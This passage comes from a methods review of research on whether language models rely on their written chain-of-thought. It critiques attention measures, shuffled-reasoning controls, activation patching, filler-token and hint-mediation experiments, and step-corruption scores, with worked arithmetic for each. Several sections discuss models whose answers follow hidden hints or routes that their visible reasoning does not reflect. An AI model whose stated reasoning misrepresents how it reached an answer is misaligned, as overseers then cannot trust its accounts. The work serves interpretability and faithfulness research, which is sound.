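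The first version, from March 2026, compared GSM8K with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. In late layers, attention to the reasoning fell by 33% on MedQA and by 20% on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty took the steeper fall as a sign that the medical reasoning goes unused. Their interpretation sounds plausible, since a model can often recall which drug treats a disease but usually has to work out a long sum.

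However, attention would also fall in late layers if earlier layers had already retrieved the necessary information, as they had by layer 25 of 34 in Zahedi and colleagues' Dallas experiment with Gemma-3-4B.

The size of the fall also depends on whether one measures it in percentage points or as a fraction of the starting share. Suppose attention sinks take 20% of the attention in the middle layers and 60% in the late ones, and the rest spreads evenly over the question and the reasoning. If the reasoning makes up 80% of those tokens, its share falls from 64% to 32%. If it makes up half of them, its share falls from 40% to 20%. Both shares fall by half, but the falls are 32 and 20 percentage points, a contrast about as large as the reported one, even though the attention pattern is the same in both cases.

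A relative fall avoids that problem but doesn't show how much attention the reasoning receives. If attention on the reasoning drops from 60% to 40% in one task and from 25% to 20% in another, the first task has the larger relative fall (33% compared with 20%) but still ends with twice as much attention on the reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty also report that 29% of attention goes to the reasoning and 71% to the question. Zhang and colleagues, who identified the reasoning-focus heads, found instead that the question received relatively little attention in the distilled R1 models. Differences in how they counted the start marker could explain much of this gap. Basu and Chakraborty's two figures add up to 100%, so the question's share may include the marker's. If the marker received 60%, the question's own tokens would receive only 11%, and excluding the marker would raise the reasoning's share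 from 29% to 72.5%. Zhang and colleagues counted the marker separately. They also averaged over all the tokens of a written-out answer, many of which restate the reasoning.

### Comparing with shuffled reasoning

In the later version, Basu and Chakraborty measured attention from the final-answer token to the reasoning at each layer of Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B and R1-Qwen-7B. They used 50 examples from each of five tasks. Then they put the sentences of each chain in random order, repeated the measurement and subtracted:

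gap = fall on the original reasoning − fall on the shuffled reasoning

The shuffled chain has the same words and length as the original and follows the same question. Any part of the fall that comes only from these features should be about equal in both versions and cancel out. Basu and Chakraborty treat the remainder as the model's processing of the text's meaning.

| Model | Steeper fall on the original text | Gap on MedQA | Gap on GSM8K |
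|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | MedQA | 3 points | 7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 5 points | 7 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MedQA | almost none | almost none |

On the original text, the fall is steeper on MedQA for all three models, as in the first version. Subtracting the fall on shuffled reasoning reverses the order for the two larger models. Shuffled reasoning must therefore also produce a steeper fall on MedQA, by more than 4 points for R1-Qwen-7B and more than 2 for Qwen3-8B. So at least part of the original contrast did not depend on whether the models followed the medical argument.

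A large fall in attention also has opposite meanings in the two versions. In the first, a steep fall on the original text counts as evidence that the model doesn't use its reasoning. In the second, if the fall on the shuffled text stays the same, a steeper fall on the original text widens the gap and counts as evidence that the model does use its reasoning. One could reconcile the two by supposing that a model quickly extracts what it needs from ordered text, so its attention falls, but keeps attending to shuffled text. But then the first version's interpretation was wrong, and the raw figures of 33% and 20% would not be evidence of unused reasoning.

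Even the new interpretation is uncertain, because different attention patterns can produce the same gap. Suppose the reasoning's share of attention falls from 60% to 30% on the original text, a relative fall of 50%. On the shuffled text, a fall from 60% to 36% would mean the model attends to the reasoning for longer, while a fall from 50% to 30% would mean it attends to the reasoning less from the start. Both are relative falls of 40%, so the gap is 10 percentage points either way. Comparing the shares would distinguish the two cases.

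Basu and Chakraborty count a gap as real engagement if it reaches a cutoff of 7 points. Both larger models have a gap of exactly 7 points on GSM8K, the task where engagement would be most expected, so the cutoff looks as if it was fitted to the results. It would be better to set the cutoff by shuffling each chain twice and comparing the two random orders. The spread of those differences would show how large a gap can arise when neither text is in the right order.

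Fifty examples per task may also be too few to measure such small differences reliably. If the gap varied between examples with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be about 2.1 points for each task's average and about 3.0 points for the difference between two tasks. The 2-point difference for Qwen3-8B would then be less than one standard error, and the 4-point difference for R1-Qwen-7B would be about 1.3 standard errors, so either could be due to chance.

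### What a model can still get from shuffled text

A model may depend heavily on its reasoning without depending on the order of the sentences. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a chain barely reduced accuracy, but that without any reasoning, two of the models tested, OLMo-3.1-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1, solved none of a set of competition maths problems. If a model can find "9 × 2 = 18" equally well anywhere in the chain, its attention may hardly change after shuffling, leaving a gap near zero even though the answer comes from the reasoning. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use its reasoning.

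A large gap is also hard to interpret, because shuffling usually moves the sentence that contains the answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on GSM8K, giving each an edited chain followed by the marker that introduces the answer. Shuffling all the steps lowered accuracy, but keeping the answer step last and shuffling the others recovered 99% of the loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 93% for Llama-3.2-1B.

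These models mostly copy the last number that looks like an answer. When Liu added a wrong number at the end of a correct chain, Qwen and Llama copied it 87% to 95% of the time. Qwen copied the number in 89% of cases when it followed "the answer is", but in 21% when it followed "Note:". Gemma-2-2B and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied wrong numbers much less often, so the shortcut may be weaker in the two larger models that Basu and Chakraborty tested.

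*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a similar effect by inserting the same wrong answer at different places in 500 GSM8K chains. The model followed it in 5% of cases when it was at the start, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end. Because the inserted text was identical, these differences show that its position matters as well as its content. The paper attributes the effect to content rather than position, because a neutral closing sentence never led to the wrong answer. That result was almost guaranteed, since a neutral sentence contains no wrong answer to follow.

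This could produce a gap on GSM8K even if the model doesn't follow the argument. A GSM8K chain normally ends with the result, so a head that attends to the end to retrieve the result will behave differently when shuffling puts another sentence there. Medical reasoning may name the favoured diagnosis several times while comparing the options, so shuffling would disrupt retrieval less. Liu found that shuffling reduced accuracy much more on tasks without arithmetic, which is another reason to doubt that one control works the same way on every task. Keeping the answer sentence last while shuffling the rest would separate the two effects.

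Researchers can also vary how much they scramble the reasoning. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) compares shuffled sentences with shuffled words, then tests levels in between by shuffling blocks of n words and calculates how much of the accuracy gap each block size recovers. For example, if accuracy is 40% with shuffled words, 70% with shuffled sentences and 58% with shuffled three-word blocks, the blocks recover 18 of the 30 points, or 0.6 of the gap. Measuring attention at the same levels would show whether an attention head responds to single words, to phrases or to the order of whole steps.

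*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) adds two controls to its study of code for data analysis, filler of the same length and reasoning from the wrong task. In one set-up, where a novice asks for a database query, scrambled reasoning gave better results than either control. The gains of about 7 to 8 points for individual models were not statistically significant after correction for the full number of comparisons. Still, scrambled reasoning appears not to be a neutral baseline, and reasoning from another problem would be a stricter one for an attention study.

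### Other differences between the tasks

Shuffling compares two versions of the same chain, so it can't control for differences between MedQA and GSM8K. The two datasets differ in at least five other ways that could affect attention.

MedQA questions often describe a patient's history, symptoms and test results at length, while a GSM8K question is usually a few sentences. Length alone could therefore give the question a larger share of attention on MedQA. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) compares question tokens with ten random vectors inserted after the question, and corrects for length much as the enrichment ratio does. Dividing by length doesn't fully solve this, because a long case history may also contain more relevant information. A direct control would be to add irrelevant details to GSM8K problems until they are as long as the MedQA questions.

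Measures of how widely attention spreads have the same problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared 24 benchmarks by the entropy of attention at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything:

H = −Σ p(j) × log p(j), summing over all positions j

Here p(j) is the attention on position j, averaged over heads. Entropy is 0 when all attention falls on one token and log n when it spreads evenly over n tokens. Uniform attention over 100 tokens gives an entropy of 4.6, and over 400 tokens it gives 6.0. A benchmark with longer questions can therefore look as if it requires more diffuse attention. Dividing the entropy by log n would at least put the benchmarks on the same scale.

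Reasoning length also differs between tasks. The four models for which Basu and Chakraborty list both tasks wrote about twice as many steps on MedQA as on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, averaged 17.1 steps on MedQA and 7.0 on GSM8K. In a longer chain, attention is divided among more sentences, so each can receive less without being less important. Bogdan and colleagues illustrate this with a chain that has two sentences that later ones widely attend to by sentence 20, each getting half the attention, and ten by sentence 100, each getting a tenth.

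Matching chains of similar length from both tasks would remove most of this difference. Wang and colleagues instead sample 101 evenly spaced positions from each response, to compare the halfway points of a 200-token response and a 2,000-token one. Positions matched this way can still fall at different stages of the reasoning. The model may be solving the problem halfway through one chain and checking a finished solution halfway through the other.

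Longer chains can change the attention pattern even when the subject stays the same. Chen and colleagues repeated their attention-centroid analysis on the competition problems of MATH-500. Averaged over 40 correct solutions, attention still moved forward through the reasoning, but individual plots were less regular than on GSM8K because the chains had more detours. Since the pattern can differ between two sets of maths problems, a difference between maths and medicine may have nothing to do with the subject.

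The format of the answer may matter even more. To answer a MedQA question with a letter, the model has to match its conclusion to one of the options in the question. Late heads would have to attend to the question even if the whole diagnosis came from the reasoning. A GSM8K answer is a number that the model can copy from the last line of its reasoning. This difference alone could make attention to the reasoning fall more steeply on MedQA. A control would be to give GSM8K problems four options, or to have the model answer the medical questions in words.

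Wang and colleagues faced a related problem because their knowledge and reasoning tasks used different prompt templates. They ran four benchmarks under both templates, keeping the model, questions and token position fixed. They measured attention only to the question and options, whose text was identical in both conditions. A study of attention to written reasoning could use the same design but would also need to keep the reasoning fixed, because a different template can change what the model writes.

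Difficulty can move a computation to different layers. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the results of large subtraction problems appeared around layers 35 to 38, and the results of smaller ones appeared as early as layers 25 to 30. If attention to the operands shifts in a similar way, the same set of "late layers" would capture the main calculation on hard problems and the clean-up after it on easy ones. Researchers should compare questions that are equally hard for the model without reasoning, and adjust accuracy for guessing. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would get 50% on GSM8K but 62.5% on multiple-choice questions with four options.

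Finally, a model may have seen some of the questions in training. If it remembers an answer, it may need neither the question's details nor the reasoning. This is easy to check for maths because GSM-Symbolic generates GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and Liu found the same copying of the last number in those problems. Medical questions are harder to vary, since changing a test result can change the diagnosis. Questions written after the model's training data ends would be a better control.

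*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) suggests that memory plays a different role in different subjects. The study disturbs a model's reasoning and its retrieval from memory separately, and records how often each disturbance changes the answer. Both rates were consistently lower in maths and logic than in other domains. This may be because models are better at detecting mistakes in maths, as the models that recovered from planted errors were. The lower rates don't simply mean that models reason about maths and remember everything else, because a model that relied on its maths reasoning might be expected to follow a disturbance in it.

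### Mathematics and open-ended questions

Zhang and colleagues made the closest comparison of attention to written reasoning across domains and found only modest differences. They repeated their analysis of the distilled R1 models on WildBench, a collection of real user requests that includes coding, creative writing and advice. The overall pattern was similar to the one on MATH-500, but the share of the answer's attention that went to the reasoning varied more, which they attribute to the wider range of requests.

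Eight of the ten heads with the largest share on WildBench were also in the top ten on MATH-500, and the other two had fairly large shares there too. R1-Llama-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would have about 0.1 heads in common on average. The same heads evidently attend most to the reasoning in very different tasks. A study could therefore choose heads on one dataset and measure how their attention changes on another, instead of averaging over every head in a layer.

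The shares weren't adjusted for length, so these results don't show that the reasoning matters equally in both domains. The comparison also probably leaves out many of the hardest problems, because Zhang and colleagues discarded responses that didn't finish within 10,000 tokens. On the first attempt, R1-Llama-8B finished only 412 of the 500 maths problems.

Most of the reasoning-focus heads are in the middle layers of the model. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* compared heads by how well their outputs distinguished its experimental conditions, and the best ones were consistently in layers 12 to 16. If the transfer from reasoning to answer happens mostly there, a fall measured in the late layers may be weak evidence about either task.

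## Experiments that change internal states

Suppose the logit lens shows "18" at the end of "9 × 2 = 18", and several heads attend to that line when the model answers. The model may still have worked out 18 directly from the question. The numbers in the question determine both the written line and the answer, so the two would agree even if neither influenced the other. Lens readings, probes and attention weights are all correlational. To find out whether a state affects the answer, a researcher has to change the state and check whether the answer changes.

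### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching, the technique behind Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic results, uses two runs that differ in one detail. In the egg problem, eggs sell for 2 dollars in the clean run, where the reasoning ends with 9 × 2 = 18, and for 3 dollars in the corrupted run, where it ends with 9 × 3 = 27. The researcher saves the residual stream at one layer and position of the clean run, writes it into the same place in the corrupted run, and runs the later layers from there.

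The usual measure is the difference between the logits of the two answers, here "1" minus "2" for a model that splits numbers into digits. Recovery is the share of the gap between the runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, recovery is (1 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.625. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. In this example, the model's preferred answer changes once recovery passes 0.5. If the clean and corrupted runs had differences of 2 and −6, the answer would change only above 0.75.

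Results also depend on which layer is patched. In the earliest layers, a token's state contains little more than the token itself, so patching it is almost the same as editing the text. After the last layer, patching a reasoning token can't affect the answer, because no layers remain in which the answer position could attend to it. The layers where recovery falls show roughly where information moves from the patched tokens to later positions.

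Strong attention to the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it, so Zhang and colleagues, who identified the reasoning-focus heads, tested this with patching on the same three distilled R1 models. They paired questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They padded the reasoning to equal length and gave both versions the same closing phrase so that the tokens lined up.

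Patching the token that named the answer in the reasoning raised recovery to about 0.5 in the paper's main example. The paper calls this highly effective in flipping the answer, but if the two runs started equally far from a tie between the answers, a recovery of 0.5 only reaches that tie. The pattern across layers is better evidence. Patches to the reasoning token stopped working in the middle layers, and patches to the tokens just before the answer started working at about the same depth. Information evidently moved from the reasoning to the answer there, close to where most of the reasoning-focus heads are.

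The effect was stronger when the closing phrase in the reasoning used the same "boxed" tag as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an induction head may then copy what followed the first tag. The experiment is good evidence that these models use the conclusion stated in their reasoning, but it doesn't show that they needed the steps before it. The pentagon problem is simple enough that they would hardly have to work through it.

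### The CoT Mediation Index

*Bypassing the Rationale* patches all the reasoning tokens at once. It replaces their states with states from a run without reasoning and measures how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. Any large patch can do damage, so it also patches an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning as a control. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) of a layer is

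CMI = max(0, D(reasoning) − D(control)) / (D(reasoning) + D(control))

where D is the fall in log-probability. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If both falls are tiny, the index is set to 0.

These are some of the results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts:

| Model | Average CMI over layers | Layers with a CMI above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | All 32 |
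| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 20 of 32, mostly in the upper half |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 11 of 28, mostly the lowest |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | None |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 1 of 36 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | The lowest 3 of 36 |

Larger models clearly didn't score higher. The paper suggests that training for reasoning strengthens the use of the written text, because Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far above phi-4, which is nearly four times its size. It also suggests that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feedforward networks, use the reasoning at more depths. Each suggestion rests mainly on one model. The table gives identical results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B and lists 32 layers for both. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so one row is probably a copying error.

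The index was close to zero almost everywhere on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On GSM8K, it tended to be higher for problems that needed more calculation.

A model with a low index may still have used its reasoning. As the paper points out, it could have read the reasoning in lower layers and moved the information to other positions. That can't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, whose index was zero even in the lowest layers, before much information could have moved.

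The control might explain it, because the random positions can include the question. Suppose patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 2, which makes the answer about 7 times less likely, and patching the control positions lowers it by 3. The index is then 0, even though the reasoning mattered a lot. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the effect, since falls of 6 and 2 give the same 0.5 as falls of 0.6 and 0.2. Reporting the two falls separately would avoid both problems.

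### Filler tokens in Qwen3-235B

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, patched text that contained no reasoning. They asked Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, to count the variables in short pieces of code, and put 100 filler tokens before the answer. The filler was the same for every question. A list of animals improved accuracy considerably, while Fibonacci numbers improved it only a little. They then copied the states of the animal tokens into runs with Fibonacci numbers and measured how much of the gap in accuracy they recovered:

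| Patched layer | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Patches at layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the gap, and patches from layer 70 up recovered none of it. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. But high recovery at layer 0 is almost inevitable, because overwriting all the filler there practically turns one run into the other. The fall in recovery between layers 30 and 70 is more informative. It suggests that later positions had already received the information they use from the filler by layer 70.

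The slightly negative values are weak evidence for the paper's proposal that late-layer states do harm. If the gap were 5 percentage points, a value of −0.13 would be a loss of only 0.65 points. Patching a single filler token recovered nothing, so the benefit depended on the sequence as a whole.

Baherwani and colleagues also used attention masking, which blocks some positions from attending to others. On four-digit multiplication without worked examples, a filler of ascending numbers raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7%. In another set of runs, the baseline was only about 42%, which makes small differences hard to trust, but the gain remained with the mask there too.

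The model can't have processed the question at the filler positions, because they had no access to it. The gain may have come from changes in position or in how attention was distributed. Extra text can therefore help a model even when no computation about the problem happens at those positions, so experiments that remove written reasoning should compare that reasoning with filler of the same length.

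### Splitting the effect of a hint

Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to study how a hint affects the answer when the reasoning never mentions it. They exchanged whole texts instead of internal vectors, and measured the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect comes from leaving the hint out but using the reasoning that the model wrote when it saw the hint:

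direct effect = P(hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, hinted reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 at baseline, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.45 with only the hinted reasoning. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so more of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning than through the direct route. These two effects needn't add up to the total effect. If the probability is 0.80 with both the hint and the hinted reasoning, the total effect is 0.70, and the remaining 0.15 comes from the interaction between the hint and the reasoning.

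The results depended on the hint:

| Hint | Three smaller models (3 to 8 billion parameters) | Two larger models |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | Indirect effect differed from zero for every model and task; which effect was larger varied | Indirect effect differed from zero for Llama-3.3-70B on both tasks and for Qwen3-32B on one |
| The answer is in the metadata | Direct effect usually larger | Indirect effect differed from zero for Llama-3.3-70B, but was negative for Qwen3-32B on both tasks |
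| Black squares mark the answer | Indirect effect usually larger | Indirect effect differed from zero for Llama-3.3-70B |

Zaman and Srivastava attribute the contrast to how explicit each hint is. The metadata contains the answer itself, so the model can use it directly and write a justification afterwards. The black squares are a subtler hint, so the model depends more on its reasoning to reach the answer.

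A positive indirect effect is not very surprising, however, because reasoning that the model wrote under a hint usually argues for the hinted answer and may even state it in the last line. Such text would probably make that answer more likely no matter who wrote it. The result is still evidence against the view that the model ignores its reasoning. Removing any sentence that states the answer would show how much of the effect comes from the argument.

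Zaman and Srivastava also report that the hinted reasoning boosts the hinted option and suppresses the others. If the options' probabilities add up to 1, these are the same change measured twice. The two can differ only when probability moves to or from tokens that aren't options.

The negative effect in Qwen3-32B means that its hinted reasoning, without the hint, made the hinted answer less likely than the original reasoning had. In those cases the hint must have worked mainly by the direct route or in combination with the reasoning. The indirect effect can't be very negative when the baseline is low; with a baseline of 0.10, for example, it can't fall below −0.10. The model had always rejected the hinted answer originally, which suggests that the baseline was low.

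### Corrupting a step and measuring the logits

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited individual reasoning steps and measured the effect on the logits. This can reveal a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same. Their score is called normalized logit difference decay (NLDD):

NLDD = 100 × (margin(clean) − margin(corrupted)) / |margin(clean)|

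The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other answers. If corrupting a step reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If the margin instead rises to 6, the score is −50. Ye and colleagues first divide every margin by the typical spread of the model's logits to make models comparable, but this constant is in both the numerator and the denominator of the score, so it cancels out.

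They tested three models on 100 problems per task, mostly keeping problems that the models had solved:

| Model | Matching brackets | PrOntoQA (logic) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

On GSM8K, all three models depended heavily on the reasoning steps. On PrOntoQA, Gemma became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning was corrupted. Ye and colleagues infer that it had already computed the answer and that the reasoning interfered. The corruption might also have helped by changing statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", since a negative statement could push the model towards "False" when that is the correct answer. For this to explain the result, the effect would have to be much stronger in Gemma than in DeepSeek, and separate results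 for true and false answers would show whether it was.

Ye and colleagues call the step with the highest average score the reasoning horizon. They place it at 70% to 85% of the chain and report that later steps have little effect or a negative one. The individual results vary more. The horizon was at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K (63% to 75%) and at steps 9 to 11 of 12 on brackets (75% to 92%). For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, it was the last of 16 steps, so the claim about later steps does not apply.

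The experiment also deletes everything after the corrupted step. Corrupting "16 − 7 = 9" in the egg problem would also remove "9 × 2 = 18", so the score combines the effect of the error with the loss of the remaining reasoning. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score might only mean the earlier steps were already sufficient. The horizon is therefore weak evidence that the last 15% to 30% of a chain is unnecessary. Replacing one step while keeping the rest would test this more directly.

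### Steps that matter as a backup

Removing a step may have no effect because another step contains the same information. The True Thinking Score, which Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tries to account for this by testing each step twice, with correct earlier steps and with altered ones:

TTS = ½ × (|P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)|)

Here s is the step and C is everything before it. C′ and s′ are versions of C and s with slightly changed numbers. P is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer if it has to answer right after the step.

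The line "3 + 4 + 9 = 16, so 9 are left" checks the egg calculation. If the earlier steps are correct, altering this check might lower P only from 0.95 to 0.93. If the earlier steps are altered, altering the check as well might lower P from 0.70 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.31. A test that altered only the check would have found an effect of 0.02.

On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, R1-Qwen-7B's reasoning steps scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most steps are decorative, including some in which the model appears to check its work.

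A step has to have a large effect in both tests to score above the 0.7 threshold. A step that matters only as a backup, or only in combination with correct earlier steps, can't score above 0.5, because half of its score is zero.

The score is also likely to miss useful early steps. Suppose a geometry solution begins by calculating a radius that it needs much later. If the model has to answer immediately, it will probably fail with or without the correct radius, so the step scores close to zero. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The small number of high scores is therefore not a good estimate of how many steps the model needs.

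Zhao and colleagues next turned the difference between the average states of high-scoring and zero-scoring steps into a steering vector. They tested it on steps with altered numbers. If the model had ignored such a step, adding the vector should make it follow the error. If the step had misled the model, subtracting the vector should make the model ignore it. These are the results for R1-Qwen-7B on another maths competition, AMC, at the best layer for each method:

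| Change to the step | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Random vector of the same length | 4.0% | 26.9% |
| Attention to the step scaled up or removed | 6.2% | 25.0% |

The steering vector clearly had more effect than a random one, but it could have made correct answers wrong by disrupting the model in some other way. The evidence would be more convincing if the new answers were the ones the altered numbers implied. Adding the vector also increased attention to the step by 193% on average, whereas changing attention at a single layer affected the answer much less in this model. How much a model uses a step apparently depends on more than the attention weights.

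### Removing shared concepts layer by layer

In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, published an experiment on concepts instead of tokens. They had five models answer each question directly and again after reasoning, keeping only questions where the two answers agreed. A sparse autoencoder split the state at the answer position into features. They then deleted the features that were active in both runs from the direct run:

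Δp = P(answer with the original state) − P(answer without the shared features)

Deleting the shared features lowered the answer's probability much more than deleting the same number of other active features, even when the deleted parts had similar total length. The effect usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, for example at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B on a logic test. It was high at most layers in the Qwen3 models, but differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

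These results also show that a correlational measure can be a poor predictor of causal effects. When feature similarity between the two runs was above the median, the causal effect was also above its median 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a question picked at random.

The experiment is less informative about whether the reasoning produced the answer. The direct run contains no reasoning, so deleting features from it can show only that the two ways of answering rely on the same internal concepts. Wang and colleagues found similar effects when they deleted the features from the run with reasoning, but they did so at the answer position, where the features could have come from the question or the reasoning. Deleting the strongest features had only a slightly larger effect, so it is also hard to tell whether the shared features mattered because they were shared or because they were strong.

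### Training with a learned attention mask

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses attention masking as a training signal. It suppresses all the reasoning tokens by adding negative numbers to their attention scores before softmax. An optimiser then adjusts these numbers for 200 steps to make the correct answer likely again. If the optimiser has to lift the suppression of a token, the answer presumably depends on that token.

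They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward based on the mask as well as the usual reward for correct answers. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, this shortened the average chain from 187 to 104 tokens on GSM8K and from 240 to 130 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy hardly changed, but they counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct, which could hide lower accuracy on single attempts.

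The reward may not have favoured reasoning that the model uses. Mask values start at −0.4, and the reward is the average mask value divided by −0.4, so a fully suppressed token contributes 1 and a fully restored token contributes 0. This formula gives a higher reward for reasoning the model can do without. Höth and colleagues intend the opposite, so the formula may be an error in the write-up.

They describe influence on the answer as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and leave testing whether faithfulness improved to future work. They also warn that the reward could discourage a model from writing phrases like "Wait, let me rethink", which may help it correct mistakes.

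### When the intervention changes the route

The main objection to all these experiments is that an intervention may change how the model reaches its answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this in gpt-oss-20b, using sums of two three-digit numbers. They wrote 256 chains in a fixed format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546".

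If the model relies on these steps, changing 511 to 611 in the second step should change the next result to 641. Averaged over the steps, the model gave the result that matched such a change only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy a final sum that had been altered, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

Kang and colleagues then let the model finish its reasoning after an error and classified 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to the final answer in 3.3%. In the others, it either added an unnecessary step that led back to the correct sum (10.0%) or gave the correct sum without comment (13.3%).

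The model may make little use of its written steps, or it may use them normally but stop when a number looks wrong. To distinguish between these explanations, Kang and colleagues patched the altered number into the second addition at one layer at a time. Patches at layers 5 to 19 usually changed the result as expected, while earlier and later ones usually didn't.

The late patches probably failed because the model had already read the number. The failure of the early patches is more surprising, since they had more layers to take effect. This failure suggests that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then relies less on the altered number.

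The researchers also fixed the attention weights. They recorded the weights from 20 other sums, with and without an altered number, and imposed them on the runs with altered numbers:

| Attention weights | Results that followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to those from other altered runs | 14.7% |
| Fixed to those from normal runs | 73.3% |

Fixing the attention weights doesn't by itself make the model follow the altered number, as the 14.7% result shows. But the model followed it more than three times as often when attention was held at its normal pattern as when attention was free to change. The edit evidently made the model switch from its usual way of reaching the answer to another, which made the written step look much less important than it normally is.

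This is strong evidence for one step of a simple sum. Most of the other steps showed the pattern less clearly, and a model may be less able to switch routes on a problem it can't easily solve again. Still, the result makes low scores on many earlier tests ambiguous. NLDD, the True Thinking Score and step removal all alter the text, so a small effect could mean either that the model ignored the step or that the edit made it stop using the step.

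### Backup pathways and unnatural states

Models can also compensate when a researcher changes only their internal states. Kang and colleagues cite the backup heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in a small GPT-2 model in 2022 and the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "18", and a backup head adds 2.5 only if the first head fails. Deleting the first head lowers the logit by just 0.5, so that head looks unimportant even though it normally adds 3.

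Patching can also produce the opposite error, making an irrelevant state look important. This can happen when a patch creates a combination of states that never occurs in normal use (an off-distribution state) and so activates a normally dormant pathway, according to Makelov and colleagues (2024), cited by Kang and colleagues. The CoT Mediation Index is especially prone to this problem because a run without reasoning has no natural counterpart to the reasoning tokens it replaces.

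Better designs can reduce these problems:

| Problem | Likely error | Design that helps |
|---|---|---|
| An edit looks wrong and the model stops using it | The step seems unimportant | Patch the middle layers, or fix attention to its normal pattern |
| A backup pathway takes over | The deleted part seems unimportant | Hold the other parts at their normal values |
| Another step contains the same information | Each step seems unimportant | Alter both steps, separately and together |
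| The patch creates an unnatural state | The patched part seems important | Copy states from a closely matched problem |
| Any large change disrupts the model | The patched part seems important | Patch other positions, or delete other features of equal total length |

It also helps to predict the new answer. If a state from the $3 version of the egg problem makes the model answer 27, general damage is unlikely to be the cause, because damage could have produced many other wrong answers.

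Patching experiments also need controls for the source of the patch. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) questions whether recovery after patching is enough to show that a state mediates the answer, and proposes source controls. For example, a researcher could patch in states from an unrelated problem. If those states restore the correct answer equally well, the original patch probably worked by removing misleading information rather than supplying the right information.

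Some of these remedies conflict. Fixing the attention weights prevents the model from switching routes, but it combines attention from one problem with the contents of another, which never happens in normal use. Kang and colleagues' comparison with weights from other altered runs partly addresses this. Both conditions are unnatural in the same way, but only one made the model follow the altered number.

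## Agreement between internal measures and behavioural tests

Researchers often present an internal measurement as confirmation of a behavioural one. For example, deleting steps may rarely change a model's answer, and the logit lens may also show the answer early. Two such results support each other only if both come from the same model and examples, the researcher said in advance what the internal measurement should show, and the internal result would be unlikely if the behavioural conclusion were wrong.

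### What would count as confirmation

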